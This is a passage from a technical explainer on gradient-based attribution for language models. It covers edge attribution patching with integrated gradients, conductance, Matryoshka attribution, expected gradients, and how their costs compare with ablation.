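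Aligning the prompts can change the quantity being explained. In one made-up medical case, adding a decisive test result lowered the width by 0.479. After the researchers aligned the prompt without the result to the longer one, the width instead rose by 0.003 between the two prompts. The IG attributions summed almost exactly to this increase, so they passed the completeness check, but they no longer explained the original drop. Across four such cases, alignment shifted the difference in width by 0.20 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1.

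In the same study, token rankings were a poor check on accuracy. With random baselines and path positions, adding samples barely changed the rankings (median correlation 0.995), but the median completeness gap was 0.065, above the study's limit of 0.01. For one case, the study therefore integrated along each of the 128 reference paths separately, using 512 points for most paths and 2,048 for five.

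Adding points for those five references required only 12% more computation than using 512 points for every reference. The resulting gaps averaged 0.004 and never exceeded 0.025. The researchers checked each reference separately, so errors couldn't cancel between references, though they could still cancel between tokens. They didn't compare these results with a run that used 2,048 points for every reference.

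### Edge attribution patching

Gradients can also attribute an output to parts of the model. A transformer consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. An edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. Researchers look for a circuit, a small set of edges that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task.

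Activation patching tests an edge directly, using a pair of prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". The model processes the first (clean) prompt, but one edge carries the value it had for the second (corrupted) prompt. If the model becomes less likely to continue with "are", the edge matters. Testing all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small this way takes a separate forward pass for each one.

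Edge attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It multiplies the change in each edge's value by the gradient for the clean prompt, so it fails when that gradient is saturated. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combine it with IG:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record every component's output, $z_u$ for the clean prompt and $z'_u$ for the corrupted one.
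2. Blend the token embeddings of the two prompts, $e$ and $e'$, at $m$ evenly spaced points.
3. Run the model on each blend and compute the gradient of a loss $L$ at the input of every component.
4. Average the $m$ gradients and multiply by the change in the edge's value.

The score of an edge from component $u$ to component $v$ is

$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^m \nabla_v L\big(e' + \tfrac km(e - e')\big).$$

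With $m = 1$ this is ordinary edge attribution patching. The blends also make it possible to use a loss that measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those for the clean prompt. That loss is at its minimum at the clean prompt, so its gradient there is zero and ordinary edge attribution patching would give every edge a score of zero.

Hanna and colleagues use only five steps. They tested nine step counts from 2 to 50 on three tasks and judged each circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when every edge outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. Two steps gave an unfaithful circuit on one task, but the larger counts all gave similarly faithful circuits. The language models in an earlier section needed about 500 steps before their completeness gap settled. Hanna and colleagues suggest that two similar prompts are closer together than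 an input and an empty baseline, and that finding a circuit may not require an accurate integral.

Their other results support the second explanation. On GPT-2 small, the five-step circuits were at least as faithful as the ordinary ones on all six tasks, and much more so on two. But the five-step scores weren't consistently closer to the true patching effects, and across all edges they ranked those effects less accurately. They did better mainly on the 50 or so most important edges, which matter most for a small circuit.

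Averaging only the gradients at the clean and corrupted prompts (the one-step trapezoid rule) did about as well as five steps on five of the six tasks. It also did better than the two-step version, which uses the same number of gradients but none at the corrupted prompt.

### Where the points lie

The points in this method lie on a straight line between input embeddings, but the activations inside the model don't follow a straight line, so multiplying an activation's average gradient by its total change doesn't give the correct integral. Suppose the input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, a hidden unit computes $h = x^2$, and the output is $h^2$. The output rises by 1, all of it through $h$, so $h$ should get a score of 1. The derivative with respect to $h$ is $2h = 2x^2$, which averages 0.67 along the line, and $h$ also changes by 1, so the method gives it a score of 0.67. With only five steps the score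 is 0.88, and adding steps moves it further from 1.

One way to correct this is conductance, which multiplies the gradient at each point by the change in the activation over that step and adds up the products. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report in *Matryoshka Attribution* that conductance and the simpler formula agree strongly on their language-model tasks, so the activations probably change at a fairly steady rate in those tasks.

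The other option is to interpolate the activations themselves. Doing this correctly means interpolating the components of one layer at a time, because changing an early component also changes the later ones. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of steps times the number of layers. Hanna and colleagues tested a version of this method by Marks and colleagues and found that its circuits were about as faithful as those from their own method. A faster version that interpolates all components at once did worse on all but one task.

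### Matryoshka attribution

Arora and colleagues' own method learns the scores by gradient descent. Every component starts with a score $s_i = 0$, and each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random number $k$ of components to keep, between 1 and $N-1$, where $N$ is the number of components.
2. Give component $i$ the mask value $\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k)$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $c_k$ is chosen so that the mask values add up to $k$.
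3. Run the model with each component's output replaced by a mixture, a share $\alpha_i$ of its own value and $1-\alpha_i$ of its value for the corrupted prompt.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores and update them.

A component with a higher score keeps more of its own value at every $k$, so the important components for a small $k$ are also important for a larger $k$.

The first step is closely related to IG. All scores are still zero, so every mask value equals $t = k/N$, and the model is at a single point on a path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. The slope of $\sigma$ at that point is $t(1-t)$. With many components and plain gradient descent, the expected first update is therefore proportional to

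$$\int_0^1 6t(1-t)\,g_i(t)\,dt$$

minus the average of this integral over all components, where $g_i(t)$ is the effect of slightly raising mask value $i$. This is a path-weighted version of IG that emphasises the middle of the path. Drawing small values of $k$ more often, with probability proportional to $1/k$, changes the weight to $2(1-t)$. For the earlier function $1.2x_1 + x_2^2$, the first weight would leave IG's attributions at 1.2 and 1, but the second would reduce the attribution of $x_2$ to 0.67.

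After the first step the components have different mask values, so the scores determine where the next gradients are computed. The final scores depend on the loss, the range of $k$ and the training settings, and they don't estimate a fixed integral. They also lack completeness, because adding the same number to every score leaves the masks unchanged, so the sum of the scores carries no information about the output.

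Arora and colleagues tested Matryoshka attribution on *MIB*, a benchmark from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025). The benchmark's main score is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. Matryoshka attribution scored 5.6 on the official leaderboard, and the runner-up scored 1.95. In Arora and colleagues' own tests on single components, it also beat IG run with 5, 10 and 30 points.

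These scores don't measure sampling error. A circuit that exactly matches the model has a faithfulness of 1, so an average of 5.6 means the selected components favour the correct answer far more strongly than the whole model does. Mueller and colleagues provide a separate score for how closely circuits match the model. Circuits with more than 50% of the model also account for half of the area.

Arora and colleagues therefore added a score that is higher when small circuits still favor the correct answer. On this score, Matryoshka attribution was ahead of IG or close behind it, depending on the component type. When small values of $k$ were drawn more often, Matryoshka attribution came out ahead, but its area score was lower.

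### Cost compared with ablation

Ablating components one by one takes one forward pass per component. IG takes $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes, however many components there are. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, five-step edge attribution patching takes about as long as 16 forward passes, including the one for the corrupted prompt. Patching all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small one by one would take about 2,000 times as long.

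The advantage can disappear with fewer components or more points. GPT-2 small has only 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, so patching each of them takes 156 forward passes. Interpolating activations separately for the 24 groups of heads and blocks, with five steps each, would take the equivalent of about 360 forward passes. In the *XU-RS* case with 128 references, the prompt had 205 text tokens. Replacing each token with its counterpart from each reference would take about 26,000 forward passes, whereas IG used 73,216 forward and backward passes.

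Ablation also measures the actual effect of replacing one component, so it is the better choice when the user wants to know that effect and has enough compute. However, ablating components one at a time doesn't measure joint effects. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, removing only one changes nothing, while IG can give credit to both.

A single backward pass can also be enough with a method other than IG. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten-point IG with RelP, which replaces the model's non-linear operations with linear ones when computing gradients. On Llama 3.1 8B, RelP did better in almost all settings and found nearly faithful circuits of about 200 neurons for matching verbs to their subjects. RelP doesn't estimate the IG integral, so its success isn't evidence that one point is enough for IG.

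### One random point per prompt

Most circuit studies average their scores over hundreds of prompt pairs. Random errors cancel in such an average, unlike the errors of an even grid, so one random point per pair can be enough. If every pair behaved like the earlier ReLU example, where the exact attribution is 1, five steps of the right rule would give an average of 0.6 for any number of pairs. With one random point per pair, the average would typically be off by 0.10 for 190 pairs and 0.04 for 1,000. Dividing the path into 190 equal intervals and placing one pair's point in each would reduce the error for 190 pairs to less than 0.01.

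The Matryoshka experiments include such a method, a version of expected gradients that uses the corrupted prompt as the baseline and draws one random point per pair. For small components such as neurons, expected gradients used up to 5,000 pairs and IG used ten points on each of up to 500 pairs, so both used the same number of gradients. On the benchmark's tasks for attention heads and MLP blocks, expected gradients was among the stronger methods, and its rankings resembled those of Matryoshka attribution.

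Expected gradients did less well at attributing behaviour to a model's weights. To find the weights that make Llama 3.1 8B refuse harmful requests, the researchers restored each method's top 1% of weights to their values before instruction training. The model's score on an instruction-following test fell from 74.7 to 71.7 with Matryoshka attribution, but to 47.5 with expected gradients, so the weights that expected gradients selected were less specific to refusal. More random points might not have helped, because the two methods also have different targets.

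Random points are a poor choice when the data set is small or each prompt needs its own explanation. With ten pairs, the typical error in the ReLU example is 0.45, which is larger than the five-step rule's error. The errors also do not cancel if a program takes absolute values before averaging over prompts. In these cases, the points must cover each prompt's path well enough to give an accurate result for that prompt alone.
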